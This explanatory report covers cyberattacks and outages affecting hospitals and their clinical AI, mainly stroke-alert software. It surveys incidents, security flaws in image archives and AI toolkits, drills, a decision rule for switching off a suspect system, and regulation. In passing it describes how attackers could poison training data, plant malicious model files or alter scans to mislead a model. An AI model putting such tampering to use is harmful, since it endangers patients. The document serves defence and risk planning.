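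The review lists 316 kinds of harm, 132 from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. The posts describe problems that rarely reach journals, such as broken door locks and pagers that kept staff from reaching dying patients. Clinicians on the research team checked that each post was relevant, but they couldn't confirm that the events took place. The list can help hospitals plan for an outage, but it doesn't show how often each harm occurs.

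### Whether the hospitals relied on AI

None of these studies separates hospitals that relied on clinical AI from those that did not. The working paper describes hospitals by characteristics such as size, location and whether they have an emergency room or an obstetric unit, but it includes nothing about AI. The San Diego studies do not report whether software analyzed the stroke patients' scans.

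The Medicare data end in 2021, and the FDA authorised the first stroke-alert software of the ContaCT type only in 2018, so many of the hospitals in the study probably used little AI. The data can't show whether hospitals that have since reorganised their work around such software would cope better or worse in an outage.

Even with newer data, the effect of losing AI would be hard to isolate. When ransomware locks a hospital's network, the scanners, image archive and patient records may all go down together, and a cloud-hosted model that still works receives no scans. An attack on the AI vendor would leave each hospital's own systems running but disable the software at every hospital that uses it at once. The damage at each hospital would probably be smaller than in a ransomware attack on its own network, but sending stroke patients to a neighbouring hospital would not restore the missing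 alerts if that hospital used the same vendor.

The two San Diego departments had working computers throughout, so any AI they used would have kept running. Their stable scan times show that a stroke team with its usual tools can handle nearly twice as many alerts for a month, but not how quickly it would work without those tools.

Neprash is leading a new project on ransomware attacks at rural hospitals and at safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*). To measure what AI adds to the harm, researchers would need to know which AI products each hospital used and when it installed them. They could then, for example, compare attacked hospitals with and without stroke software, though they would have to account for differences in size and staffing.

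## Incidents and security flaws in systems in use

Accounts of single incidents show how a fault in one system reaches a particular patient. Studies of death rates provide little information about this because they combine many attacks. Most incident accounts rely on statements from the attacked organisation, which often gives few details while police investigate, so the cause can remain unconfirmed for months.

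### When a shared supplier fails

Elekta, a Swedish company, makes radiotherapy machines and software for managing cancer treatment. In April 2021 attackers broke into a cloud system that held data for its American customers, and Elekta took the system offline. Chase and colleagues count more than 170 affected facilities.

Doctors usually divide a course of radiotherapy into small doses over several weeks. Before each dose, staff need the patient's plan, which sets the shape and strength of the beam, and a record of the doses already given. Without these, a hospital may be unable to treat anyone safely even if its machine works. Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut stopped radiotherapy for several days and sent some patients to other hospitals.

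The attackers had access for some time before anyone lost service. Northwestern Memorial HealthCare in Chicago later told its patients that the attackers had access from 2 to 20 April and copied a database. Public accounts of the attack include stolen data and lost service, but no altered treatment plan. However, attackers who spend more than two weeks in a system that holds clinical data may be able to change some of it.

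On 3 June 2024 the ransomware group Qilin disabled the computers of Synnovis, a laboratory in London. Synnovis tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors, and two hospital trusts own it jointly with the company SYNLAB, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). Blood testing immediately fell to 10% of its normal level, according to Claims Journal's *NHS Cyberattack in UK Inflicted Long-Term Harm on Patient Health* (2025). The hospitals' doctors, wards and operating theatres were still available, but many decisions depended on results that the laboratory could not supply.

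NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* reports that the two trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. The trusts also could no longer cross-match blood, a test that checks whether a donor's blood suits a particular patient. They used type O instead, which is safe for nearly everyone. This contributed to a national shortage, which affected hospitals that had never used Synnovis. Other laboratories took over much of the testing for about three months, and the trusts did not resume issuing all blood types until the autumn.

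A supplier's mistake can cause similar disruption without an attack. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update, which Microsoft estimated crashed 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

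In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Jeffrey Tully, Christian Dameff and colleagues used internet scans to check which services at American hospitals had stopped responding during the outage. Of the 2,232 hospitals they could observe, 759 (34%) had at least one disrupted service. They classified 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services as directly related to patient care, such as access to health records or fetal monitoring. More than half of the services were back within six hours.

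CrowdStrike rejected the study as "junk science". It objected that the researchers had not checked whether the affected networks ran its software, and that Microsoft's cloud service had a separate outage around the same time. The objection is reasonable for any single hospital, and the 34% may include some unrelated failures. But the scans covered only services reachable from the internet, so they missed any crash confined to a hospital's internal network.

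A stroke-alert vendor may run another company's security software on its servers, so a similar fault in that software could cut off alerts to all the hospitals it serves at once.

### Two American hospitals in autumn 2026

The University of New Mexico Health System has the state's only top-level trauma centre, burn unit and children's hospital. On 26 October 2026, its staff received phone alerts about a cyberattack, with instructions to unplug all desktop computers and disconnect mobile devices from the hospital Wi-Fi. The hospital diverted ambulances for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the rest of the day (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). It also cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics (SecurityWeek, 2026, *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients*).

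Some of this disruption probably came from unplugging every computer, which stops an attack from spreading but also takes working machines away from staff. The decision seems to have been worthwhile, since the hospital reported two days later that all its facilities were fully functional.

A new ransomware group called BYOD claimed responsibility for the attack and said it had compromised 36,000 machines. Hospital officials say the attackers reached only end-user devices, such as desktop computers, and not the core servers (EMS1, *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if most of the 36,000 machines were desktops. *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group apologised, offered free decryption keys and said it had not known that the devices helped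 patients. The group still threatened to keep the stolen data and asked individuals for $2,500 to destroy their information.

An offer of decryption keys suggests that the attackers had locked some machines, which would make this a ransomware attack. But the offer comes from the criminals, and the hospital did not answer when Greig asked whether ransomware was involved. The FBI's forensic analysis matters for patients as well as for any prosecution. If the attackers stayed on desktops, they probably had little chance to change stored scans or results. If they reached the servers, the hospital would need to check for such changes as well as confirm that the systems had started up again.

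Monadnock Community Hospital, a 25-bed hospital in Peterborough, New Hampshire, had a much longer outage. Network problems appeared on the afternoon of 8 November, and the hospital began diverting ambulances the next day. Topping (2026), in *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*, reports that on 11 November the hospital kept its emergency department open and continued emergency surgery, but stopped major planned operations and non-urgent laboratory tests and scans. The laboratory reserved its capacity for urgent cases and patients already in the hospital.

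The hospital had hoped to restore cancelled services by 30 November. On 1 December it told the community that it had restored "several internal programs", but it could not give a date for full recovery (McLaughlin, *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*, 2026). Ambulances were still going to other hospitals on 3 December, more than three weeks after the diversion began (EMS1, *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another*, 2026).

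Although the hospital has only 25 beds, diverting ambulances for that long put pressure on its neighbours. Cheshire Medical Center in Keene, the nearest alternative for many patients, took in more patients and asked ambulance crews to use hospitals in Manchester or Concord when possible. Both cities are farther from Peterborough than Keene is. In December, Cheshire was still asking crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when it was safe.

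The cause of the outage at Monadnock remains unconfirmed. For the first few days, the hospital would not say whether the outage was related to a cyberattack. It has since called it a "cyber incident", and federal law enforcement is investigating, but the hospital has not said publicly whether anyone demanded a ransom. The coverage of both hospitals is about ambulances, appointments and computers, and doesn't establish whether either lost any clinical AI.

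### Blaming a death on an attack

In 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that one of its patients had died unexpectedly during the Synnovis attack. Its safety investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, which the hospital attributed to the attack. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the hospital did not disclose the date of death or the patient's age. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much difference an earlier result would have made.

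Counts of less serious harm from the same attack changed as investigators gathered more reports. In November 2024 the local NHS body recorded five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none of severe harm. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* reports that NHS data Bloomberg News later obtained showed two severe and 11 moderate cases. The BBC article cites a Health Service Journal count of nearly 600 incidents, 170 of which harmed patients: one severely, 14 moderately and the rest slightly.

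The number of severe cases went from none to two and then to one, so the counts probably cover different organisations or classify some patients differently. All three counts could be too low. Saif Abed, a former NHS doctor who works on cybersecurity, told Bloomberg that harm from delayed treatment can emerge months or years later, when it is hard to link to the attack.

An earlier case in Germany shows that first accounts can be wrong. In September 2020 ransomware disrupted the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, which stopped accepting emergency patients. An ambulance took a 78-year-old woman with a damaged aorta to a hospital in Wuppertal, about 30 km away. Her treatment started about an hour late, and she died. News outlets around the world described her as possibly the first person killed by ransomware, and prosecutors in Cologne opened an investigation into negligent homicide.

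After about two months, prosecutors concluded that they could not hold the attackers responsible for the patient's death. Markus Hartmann, the lead prosecutor, said that her illness was the sole cause and that she would probably have died even if the first hospital had admitted her. Cluley's *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday* repeated the early version of the story in October 2026 without mentioning the prosecutors' conclusion.

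A prosecutor has to prove that an attack caused a death, while a safety investigation looks for anything that contributed to it. The Düsseldorf decision therefore doesn't rule out that such delays harmed other patients, and the King's finding doesn't establish that the patient would otherwise have lived. The London case may still reach a court. In May 2026, Japanese police arrested a 28-year-old Russian on holiday in Osaka, on a German warrant concerning an attack on a German company (Greig, 2026, *Japan confirms arrest of Russian Qilin operative, extradition to Germany*). Cluley reports that German detectives are now looking at possible links to Synnovis, and that British police are reportedly considering whether their own inquiry could support a charge of unlawful killing.

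The Medicare research avoids some of this difficulty by estimating extra deaths on average, without identifying the patients. Blame would be harder to establish for a single patient whose scan should have triggered a stroke alert but didn't than in either of these cases. An investigator would have to show that the software would normally have flagged the scan, that the specialist would have acted sooner, and that the time saved would have changed the outcome.

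### Flaws in devices and image archives

Security researchers regularly find weaknesses in medical products before any known attack has exploited them. Mitra and colleagues cite a survey of 966 medical products from 117 vendors that found 993 known flaws. Working attack code was publicly available for 160 of them. Health software applications contained 741 of the 993 flaws, so a hospital that concentrates on physical devices could overlook most of them.

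The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays a patient's heart rhythm, oxygen level and blood pressure. In January 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that the monitor's software contained a fixed internet address unconnected with the hospital. The monitor could send patient data to that address and accept files from it that overwrote the monitor's own. Whoever controlled the address could therefore have changed how the monitor worked, possibly making it display false readings. The FDA said at the time that it knew of no injuries, deaths or security incidents linked to the flaw.

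CISA called this function a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into a device. The security company Claroty disagreed and concluded that careless design was more likely than a plot, because the product manual openly tells hospitals to use the same address for their own central monitoring station. Claroty's explanation seems to fit the published address better, but patients faced the same danger either way. As with a compromised glucose sensor, false readings would also mislead any AI model that used them.

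Some hospitals leave their image archives open to the internet. In 2023, the security company Aplite found more than 3,800 such servers in 111 countries, holding information on about 16 million patients. Fewer than 1% of the servers had effective access controls. Aplite estimated that outsiders could have read and tampered with 39.3 million records.

In February 2025 CISA warned that older versions of Orthanc, a free image server popular in hospitals and research, didn't require a password by default when remote access was on. An intruder could have read, changed or deleted images. Neither warning identified a patient whose scan had been altered. But tampering in an archive can mislead the radiologist as well as the AI, and a server without password protection may keep no useful record of who accessed it.

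### Flaws in the software that builds and runs models

MONAI is a free toolkit that many researchers and companies use to build AI for medical images. In September 2025 its developers disclosed three serious flaws in version 1.5.0 and earlier. All three arose because the toolkit did not check files carefully enough. A malicious model file or dataset could run the attacker's code or overwrite other files on the computer of a developer who opened it. The attacker could then alter the training images or the model before a hospital received the product. There are no public reports of an attack that used these flaws.

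This gives some support to the threat analyses that identify doctored files in public repositories as a risk. It also shows that testing the model itself may not reveal an attack, because a downloaded model could score well on every test image and still have compromised the computer that opened it.

NVIDIA's Triton is server software that runs inputs through a model and returns the results. In August 2025 the security company Wiz showed that an outsider without a password could combine three flaws to take complete control of a Triton server. Wiz said an attacker could then steal the model, expose data or manipulate the model's answers. NVIDIA released a corrected version, but a hospital has to rely on its vendor to install it. Neither company reported that anyone had used the flaws in an attack.

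Attackers have also exploited Ray, another program of this type, which spreads AI work over many computers. Its makers designed it for use inside a protected network, but some users connected it directly to the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into such servers for at least seven months, including some in biopharmaceutical companies. They mainly used the computers to mine cryptocurrency and looked for passwords and other valuable data. Control of the servers could also have let them tamper with models silently, but they chose to make money instead, as the sceptical view of attackers' motives would predict.

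### What incident records leave out

The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions from device makers, hospitals and the public. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of reports on AI devices in which over 80% of events involved problems acquiring data, so the device received no data or wrong data. This could be because the models themselves rarely fail, or because people notice missing data more readily than a wrong result.

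The spread of reports across specialties fits this second explanation. Although most AI devices are in radiology, Mitra and colleagues found relatively more reported events for products used for blood chemistry, the heart and the nervous system. These products may be more dangerous, but their errors may also be easier to notice. A person with diabetes who feels ill can check a suspicious glucose reading within minutes, while a patient has no way to find out that software misread a scan.

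A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined 950 authorised AI devices and found that 60 had been recalled, some more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, so makers can recognise wrong results in products on the market. However, a recall depends on someone finding a fault that the maker can describe and correct. If an attacker altered results at one hospital for a month and then left, the product would have no such fault.

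American health organisations must also report large breaches of patient data to the government, which publishes them. Each entry gives the number of people affected and a broad category such as hacking. It has no field for whether the intruders changed anything, so even a complete and accurate report would not show whether any diagnosis had been wrong.

Evidence of a single attack can also be split between these collections. A radiologist who reports a missed clot to the FDA may not know about an intrusion at the vendor, whose security team may not know about the clot. Somebody would have to compare the radiologist's report with the vendor's to recognise the attack.

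### The search for a confirmed silent attack

There is no publicly confirmed case of attackers silently altering the results of a clinical AI system in use. The known incidents are outages, data thefts and flaws that researchers found before attackers did. Either silent alteration is very rare, or it has happened and nobody has recognised it.

Wrong results from ordinary software errors can go unrecognised for years, even when nobody is trying to hide them. In 2016 Britain's medicines regulator warned family doctors about a heart-risk calculator built into SystmOne, a widely used records system. A fault dating back to 2009 had caused the calculator to give some patients the wrong risk score. Doctors used those scores to decide who needed drugs to lower cholesterol.

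Silent sabotage has also happened in another industry. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Its creators had great resources and a political goal, and they needed the damage to look like ordinary equipment trouble. A hospital would rarely be worth that effort, except perhaps to a state that wanted to harm a particular patient.

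The absence of cases still counts for something. Suppose that each silent attack had a 2% chance of coming to light, through an investigation, an arrest or a boastful criminal. The chance that *n* attacks would all stay hidden is then

$$(1 - 0.02)^n$$

If each attack had a 2% chance of being discovered, the chance that 50 attacks would all stay hidden is about 36%, so an empty record would be unsurprising. For 200 attacks, it is under 2%. The true chance of discovery is unknown and could be much lower than 2% in hospitals that don't monitor their AI. If it were 0.2%, the chance that all 200 attacks would stay hidden is about two in three.

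The lack of reported tampering with clinical results seems mostly due to its rarity rather than a failure to detect it, because the attackers known to have broken into hospitals and AI servers wanted money and had quicker ways to get it. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a few isolated attacks, especially on one patient or one hospital. Incident reports would be more informative if investigators routinely compared clinical results with the original scans after an intrusion, as well as checking what data had been taken.

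## Simulations, drills and the decision to switch a suspect system off

A hospital that suspects a problem with its AI may have to act before anyone knows whether an attack has happened. Past incidents are a poor guide because they do not show how patients would have fared if the hospital had chosen differently. Researchers can run the same incident several times in a simulation or drill, changing one thing each time.

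### A trauma room without its scanner

In *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures*, Willing, Ebbers and colleagues (2025) built a computer model of the emergency trauma room at the university hospital in Münster, Germany. The model divides care into 26 tasks, from the ambulance crew's handover to surgery or intensive care. Each task occupies certain staff, equipment and rooms for a set time, so a patient has to wait if someone else is in the only CT scanner. The researchers used the hospital's trauma records to define six groups of patients with similar injuries, each with its own route and timings. They sent 12 simulated patients through the process, two from each group.

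In one scenario, ransomware disabled the scanner completely. A 30-minute outage lengthened care by less than 10%, a 120-minute outage by 47%, and a 230-minute outage by up to 128%. Care took 69 minutes on average when patients came one at a time and nothing was broken. If the percentages apply to that figure, the 120-minute outage added about 33 minutes per patient and the 230-minute outage added up to 89.

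In another scenario, a security measure slowed the scanner without stopping it. The delay was negligible at 80% of the scanner's normal efficiency but grew quickly below that. This scenario is closer to losing stroke AI, which leaves the scanner working but may slow the reading of scans. A slower step does little harm while there is spare capacity, so a hospital might barely notice the loss until it gets busy.

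The model covers one unusually well-documented process at one hospital, though staff often recorded the times only after treatment. It measures delay but not injury, because the researchers still lacked realistic data for the software to estimate when a patient would suffer lasting damage. They also assumed the worst case for the scanner, although some scanners keep working on their own after an attack. Above all, the model cannot represent silent failure, because the simulated scanner produces either a correct image or none.

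### Staged attacks and outages

*Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* (Straw, Brass and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop in London in February 2023, where 52 people, 20 of them clinicians, discussed six invented incidents. In one, attackers had broken into an imaging system, and nobody knew whether they had altered any scans. The patients included one with a possible brain bleed.

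Across the scenarios, clinicians tended to want to shut down suspect technology, although they accepted that this might be unnecessary and could cause delays and more harm. They also worried about what switching a device off would do and whether it had a safe mode. Yet one participant thought that 99.9% of clinicians wouldn't expect a device to fail. A single warning could therefore make clinicians who had trusted a device completely stop trusting it at all. The participants were only describing what they would do. The researchers wanted future workshops to include more specialties, such as radiology and neurology.

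In an earlier experiment, reported in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021) asked 20 intensive care nurses to look after patients played by actors, without telling them that the study was about cyberattacks. The researchers made the bedside monitors show dangerously low blood pressure, one patient at a time, while the actors said they felt well. No nurse rejected the readings at that stage. Twelve stopped trusting the monitors after all six on the ward raised the alarm and a colleague who was in on the experiment dropped hints. Of the other eight, four were unsure and stopped acting, and four went on to give treatment that would have harmed a real patient.

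The nurses who caught the attack talked more with the patients and spent more time at the central screen showing every patient's readings. A stroke team has fewer clues, because a patient with a blocked artery won't reveal the software's error by feeling well, and a missed alert doesn't set off six alarms at once.

Drills for loud failures have mostly tested whether staff can cope. In Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues (2024), *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation*, an intensive care doctor successfully treated four simulated patients without records, laboratory results or normal imaging, for example by using bedside ultrasound to look for internal bleeding. The doctor had worked through a real ransomware attack but still did not immediately suspect a cyberattack when the systems went down. Because the exercise had only one participant, it shows that such a drill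 is feasible but not how well doctors in general would do.

A drill can also assume a milder outage than an attack might cause. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes an exercise for staff at Yongin Severance Hospital in which patient records and electronic ordering failed but the internal network kept running. The backup prescribing tool relied on internal messaging, so it would be useless in an attack that also took down the network.

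### How many minutes stroke AI saves

A hospital deciding whether to switch off a suspect stroke AI needs to know what it would lose by doing so. The best evidence is the randomised trial mentioned earlier, *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Four specialist hospitals in the Houston area switched on Viz.ai's software one after another, in a mostly random order. The staggered start helps separate the software's effect from any gradual improvement in stroke care.

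The trial left out patients who arrived from smaller hospitals, but three newer studies include them. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) compared patients before and after two local hospitals in Catalonia began using AI results in transfer decisions. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison across a Swedish region. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues) compared patients whose scans went through the software with patients at the same group of hospitals whose scans did not.

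| Study | Interval | Median or average change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Arrival to start of clot removal | 11 minutes shorter |
| Olive-Gadea and colleagues | Arrival to request for transfer | 2 minutes shorter, not significant |
| Karlsson and colleagues, whole region | Scan to start of clot removal | 12 minutes shorter |
| Karlsson and colleagues, smaller hospitals | Scan to start of clot removal | 21 minutes shorter |
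| Nagaratnam and colleagues | Arrival to departure for a specialist hospital | 64 minutes shorter |

The English figure probably overstates the effect. Staff used the software for just over half the patients, and those patients had more severe strokes, which may have prompted faster action anyway. The Catalan result is compatible with anything from a saving of about six minutes to a delay of about four. Neurologists there could already view scans remotely, so the software had less to add. Time from arrival to clot removal fell by 31 minutes, but the local hospitals had also begun to do far more CT angiograms, which spared many patients a repeat scan after transfer. The specialist hospital in Sweden had no significant gain overall.

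Part of the time saved may come from the app's messaging. Ebirim, Le and Samaha (2026), in *Workflow Improvements From Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Algorithms*, reanalysed the Houston trial and found that treatment started 2.6 minutes sooner for each additional comment per patient. Teams that write more comments may just be better organised. But if the messaging itself saves time, a hospital that turned off the analysis and kept the messaging might lose less than 11 minutes.

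The Houston, Catalan and Swedish studies found no clear difference in how well patients functioned after 90 days, but all three were probably too small to detect the effect of such modest time savings. In England, 5.9% of patients had a clot removed when staff used the software and 3.4% when they didn't. If the software caused even part of that difference, it also helps find patients who would otherwise go untreated, and measuring only the time saved misses that benefit.

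### A rule for switching off

Switching the software off gives up its speed for certain. Leaving it on keeps the speed if the software is sound, but if it is compromised, some patients get false reassurance and wait longer. Let *q* be the probability that the system is compromised, *B* the minutes a sound system saves per patient with a blocked artery, and *H* the minutes a compromised system costs. Both are averages, measured against having no AI. The expected saving from leaving the system on is

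$$(1-q)B - qH$$

This falls below zero, and the hospital should switch the system off, when

$$q > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

Suppose that a sound system saves 10 minutes, and that a compromised one delays 30% of patients by 60 minutes and gives the other 70% no benefit, so that *H* is 18. The threshold is then 10/28, or about 36%. These figures are made up, although 10 minutes is close to the Houston result. If the other 70% still got their alerts 10 minutes early, *H* would be 11 and the threshold about 48%.

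| Minutes a sound system saves | 10% of patients delayed by an hour (*H* = 6) | 30% delayed (*H* = 18) | All delayed (*H* = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 22% | 8% |
| 10 | 63% | 36% | 14% |
| 20 | 77% | 53% | 25% |

The clinicians at the London workshop who wanted to shut everything down were acting as if the threshold were close to zero. That makes sense for a system that saves little time or could do great damage, but less sense for a small hospital where the system saves 20 minutes and radiologists would soon catch most errors. If a compromised system might cause some patients to miss treatment altogether, *H* should be much higher than a simple count of delays suggests.

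The threshold also depends on the quality of the fallback. If care without AI takes five minutes longer than the hospital assumed, perhaps because unaided skills have declined, a sound system saves 15 minutes instead of 10 and a compromised one adds 13 instead of 18. The threshold then rises to 15/28, or 54%. If an extra radiologist makes care without AI five minutes faster, it drops to 5/28, or 18%. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* reports an experiment in which 21 British clinicians were slower and less accurate at finding blockages without the software, though they read only 20 scans.

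The hardest number to estimate is *q*. Suppose that one system in 1,000 is compromised in a given month, and that a monitor catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. After an alarm, the probability of compromise is still only about 1.6%. A changed answer from a locked model on an old test scan is much stronger evidence. Whether an attack or an ordinary fault broke the model doesn't affect the decision to switch it off, because it is equally unsafe either way.

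A short pause causes very little delay at one hospital. If the hospital scans five patients a day for suspected stroke and one in ten has a blockage, it can expect one such patient every two days. Switching the system off for four hours while the vendor runs tests would add less than a minute of treatment delay on average. The rule matters more when the doubt will last for weeks, or when a vendor has to decide for many hospitals at once. Across 1,000 hospitals of this size, the same four hours would delay treatment for about 83 patients by 10 minutes each.

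The calculation leaves out data theft and the risk that attackers could use the connection to get into the hospital's systems, both of which favour switching off. It also assumes that switching off removes the danger, which would not be true if attackers had altered scans in the hospital's own archive.

### Between on and off

A hospital can leave the alerts on but have someone read every scan immediately, without waiting for an alert. The software can then still speed up treatment but is less likely to delay it. Swedish radiologists already work in much this way, reporting each scan directly to the neurologist while the software provides a second opinion. This takes more staff time. In the earlier example, the software flagged about 212 of 1,000 scans, so a specialist who normally opens only flagged scans would have to open nearly five times as many.

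Suppose this arrangement saves six minutes if the system is sound and adds two if it is compromised. With the illustrative figures above, it is better than leaving the system fully on when *q* is above 20%, and better than switching it off when *q* is below 75%. A hospital with enough readers would therefore rarely need to choose between leaving the system fully on and switching it off.

Hiding a suspect system's negative results is less disruptive than switching it off. Staff still see possible blockages, which they can check, but are no longer told that an artery is clear. Olive-Gadea and colleagues point out that a specialist can immediately look again at an artery the software has marked on an angiogram. A prediction from a plain CT scan can't be checked this way, because the software reports only a high or low probability. In their study, 20 of the 69 transferred patients whom the software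 rated as low probability on plain CT went on to have a clot removed, so even a working system's negative result deserved little trust. Even with negative results hidden, staff may take the absence of an alert to mean that an artery is clear, and a product that only sends alerts has no negative results to hide.

A hospital could also run a copy of the model on its own server. This would keep most of the speed and avoid a compromised cloud server, but the hospital would need suitable hardware, staff to maintain it, the vendor's agreement and a version of the model that predates the attack. A local copy would not protect against poisoned training data or altered scans, and ransomware on the hospital's network could disable it.

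Finally, the hospital could turn off the analysis but keep sharing images and messages. If attackers may control the vendor's app, staff need another channel. *When all computers shut down* describes an Irish orthopaedic service that used printed scans, secure messaging and sometimes WhatsApp to arrange transfers during an attack. The article adds that Israeli data security law prohibits such use, so hospitals should choose a lawful channel in advance.

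### Before reconnecting

There seems to be no tested checklist for reconnecting clinical AI after a suspected attack, but the ways systems fail suggest what it should contain. The vendor has to find out how the attackers got in, close that route and replace any passwords or keys they could have taken. It should then rebuild the server and restore the model and its settings from copies made before the intrusion. The most recent backup may be unsafe, because intruders can have access for weeks before anyone shuts the system down, as they did at Elekta.

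Next, the hospital should send scans with known answers all the way from the scanner to the specialist's phone and compare the results with those from before the incident. The set should include normal scans and scans showing different kinds of blockage, because an attacker may have changed how the software handles only one type.

Before each hospital in the Houston trial went live, staff sent the software test images from the hospital's scanners and ran it on patients' scans with its alerts off. A hospital that is reconnecting could do the same and compare the hidden results with its radiologists' independent reports. If it saw one blockage every two days, this comparison would take about six weeks to reveal even a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70%, so the hospital should also rerun stored scans from past patients.

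Records made during an outage can also cause problems once systems are back on. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, from a group of medical physicists, describes a 2020 ransomware attack on a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network. Radiologists read images on the scanners' own screens, saved them to discs and wrote reports on paper. Afterwards, staff had to send the images to the archive by hand and dictate the reports again. If a stroke AI is back on when such a backlog arrives, it could send urgent alerts about patients treated days earlier.

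The hospital should also rerun the scans from the period when the system may have been compromised. It will usually be too late to remove a clot that the software missed, but a missed lung nodule or aneurysm may still be treatable.

Applied literally, the rule would allow reconnection as soon as the probability of compromise fell below 36%. Few hospitals would accept that much risk, and they don't have to. Another night of test scans adds a few minutes of expected delay at a single hospital, so it can keep testing until further checks are unlikely to change the decision.

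## What regulators and standards require of device makers

After a suspected attack, a hospital can use only the logs, test routes and fallback modes that the maker has built into the product. Device law in the United States and Europe determines how much of this a maker must provide, but most of the detail is in non-binding documents.

### Which documents bind

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, to the main U.S. law on medical devices. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Stroke software on a cloud server meets this definition. A maker must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale. It must also release updates and maintain processes that give "reasonable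 assurance" of security.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) describes how a maker can show that it meets these duties. The current version, issued on 3 February 2026, is final but contains only recommendations, so a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA issued the revision in a category meant for minor policy changes and technical clarifications.

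The FDA published separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 and does not seem to have finalized it yet. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, and Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* suggested that it might not appear until late 2026.

AAMI, an American association that writes standards for medical technology, published a report called CR515 in 2025. The report covers threats specific to machine learning, from the collection of training data to maintenance, and supplements an existing AAMI standard on device security (ANSI, *AAMI CR515:2025*). AAMI (2026) says it chose a short consensus report over a full standard because the threats were emerging quickly. The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards in February 2026, so makers can cite it in their applications, but they don't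 have to follow it.

In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation already binds makers. The AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an independent assessor, such as software that helps diagnose strokes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, which now start on 2 August 2028 for medical devices, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Guidance published in June 2025 by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board treats the two laws as complementary. Makers have to satisfy both but can use one set of technical documents.

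| Document | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding on applications since 29 March 2023 |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, but only recommendations |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Apparently still a draft |
| AAMI CR515 | Voluntary, recognised by the FDA |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding on hospitals and their contractors; stricter version delayed |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding |
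| EU AI Act, duties for medical devices | Binding from 2 August 2028 |

### Attack resistance

Section 524B doesn't define "reasonable assurance", so makers rely on the FDA's guidance to learn what the agency expects. The FDA recommends that they start with a threat model covering the whole system, including hospital networks and cloud servers. They should assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. The maker of the stroke system should therefore plan for altered scans and for alerts that never arrive.

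The maker should then show that its safeguards work. The FDA recommends checking that data come from a trusted source and are unaltered, verifying software before it runs, and giving each user only the access they need. It warns against relying on simple error-detecting codes, which catch accidental corruption but not deliberate changes. It also notes that even a cryptographic check can't show whether the data were valid in the first place, the weakness of signatures described earlier.

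The FDA asks for a separate analysis of attacks that could harm many patients at once. Its example is a ward where every bedside monitor restarts together and there are too few staff to watch the patients. For a stroke AI vendor, the equivalent is one compromised server that suppresses alerts at every hospital it serves. The vendor would have to explain what limits the damage, such as separate systems for different groups of hospitals.

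The FDA recommends testing devices with malformed inputs, checking for known vulnerabilities, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. The report on a penetration test should describe the testers' expertise, their independence from the developers, and the test's scope, length and results. The FDA's list doesn't mention adversarial images or poisoned training data. The listed tests are sensible for ordinary software, but an adversarial image is a well-formed file, so a stroke product could reject every malformed input and still misread a scan that someone had altered by 2%.

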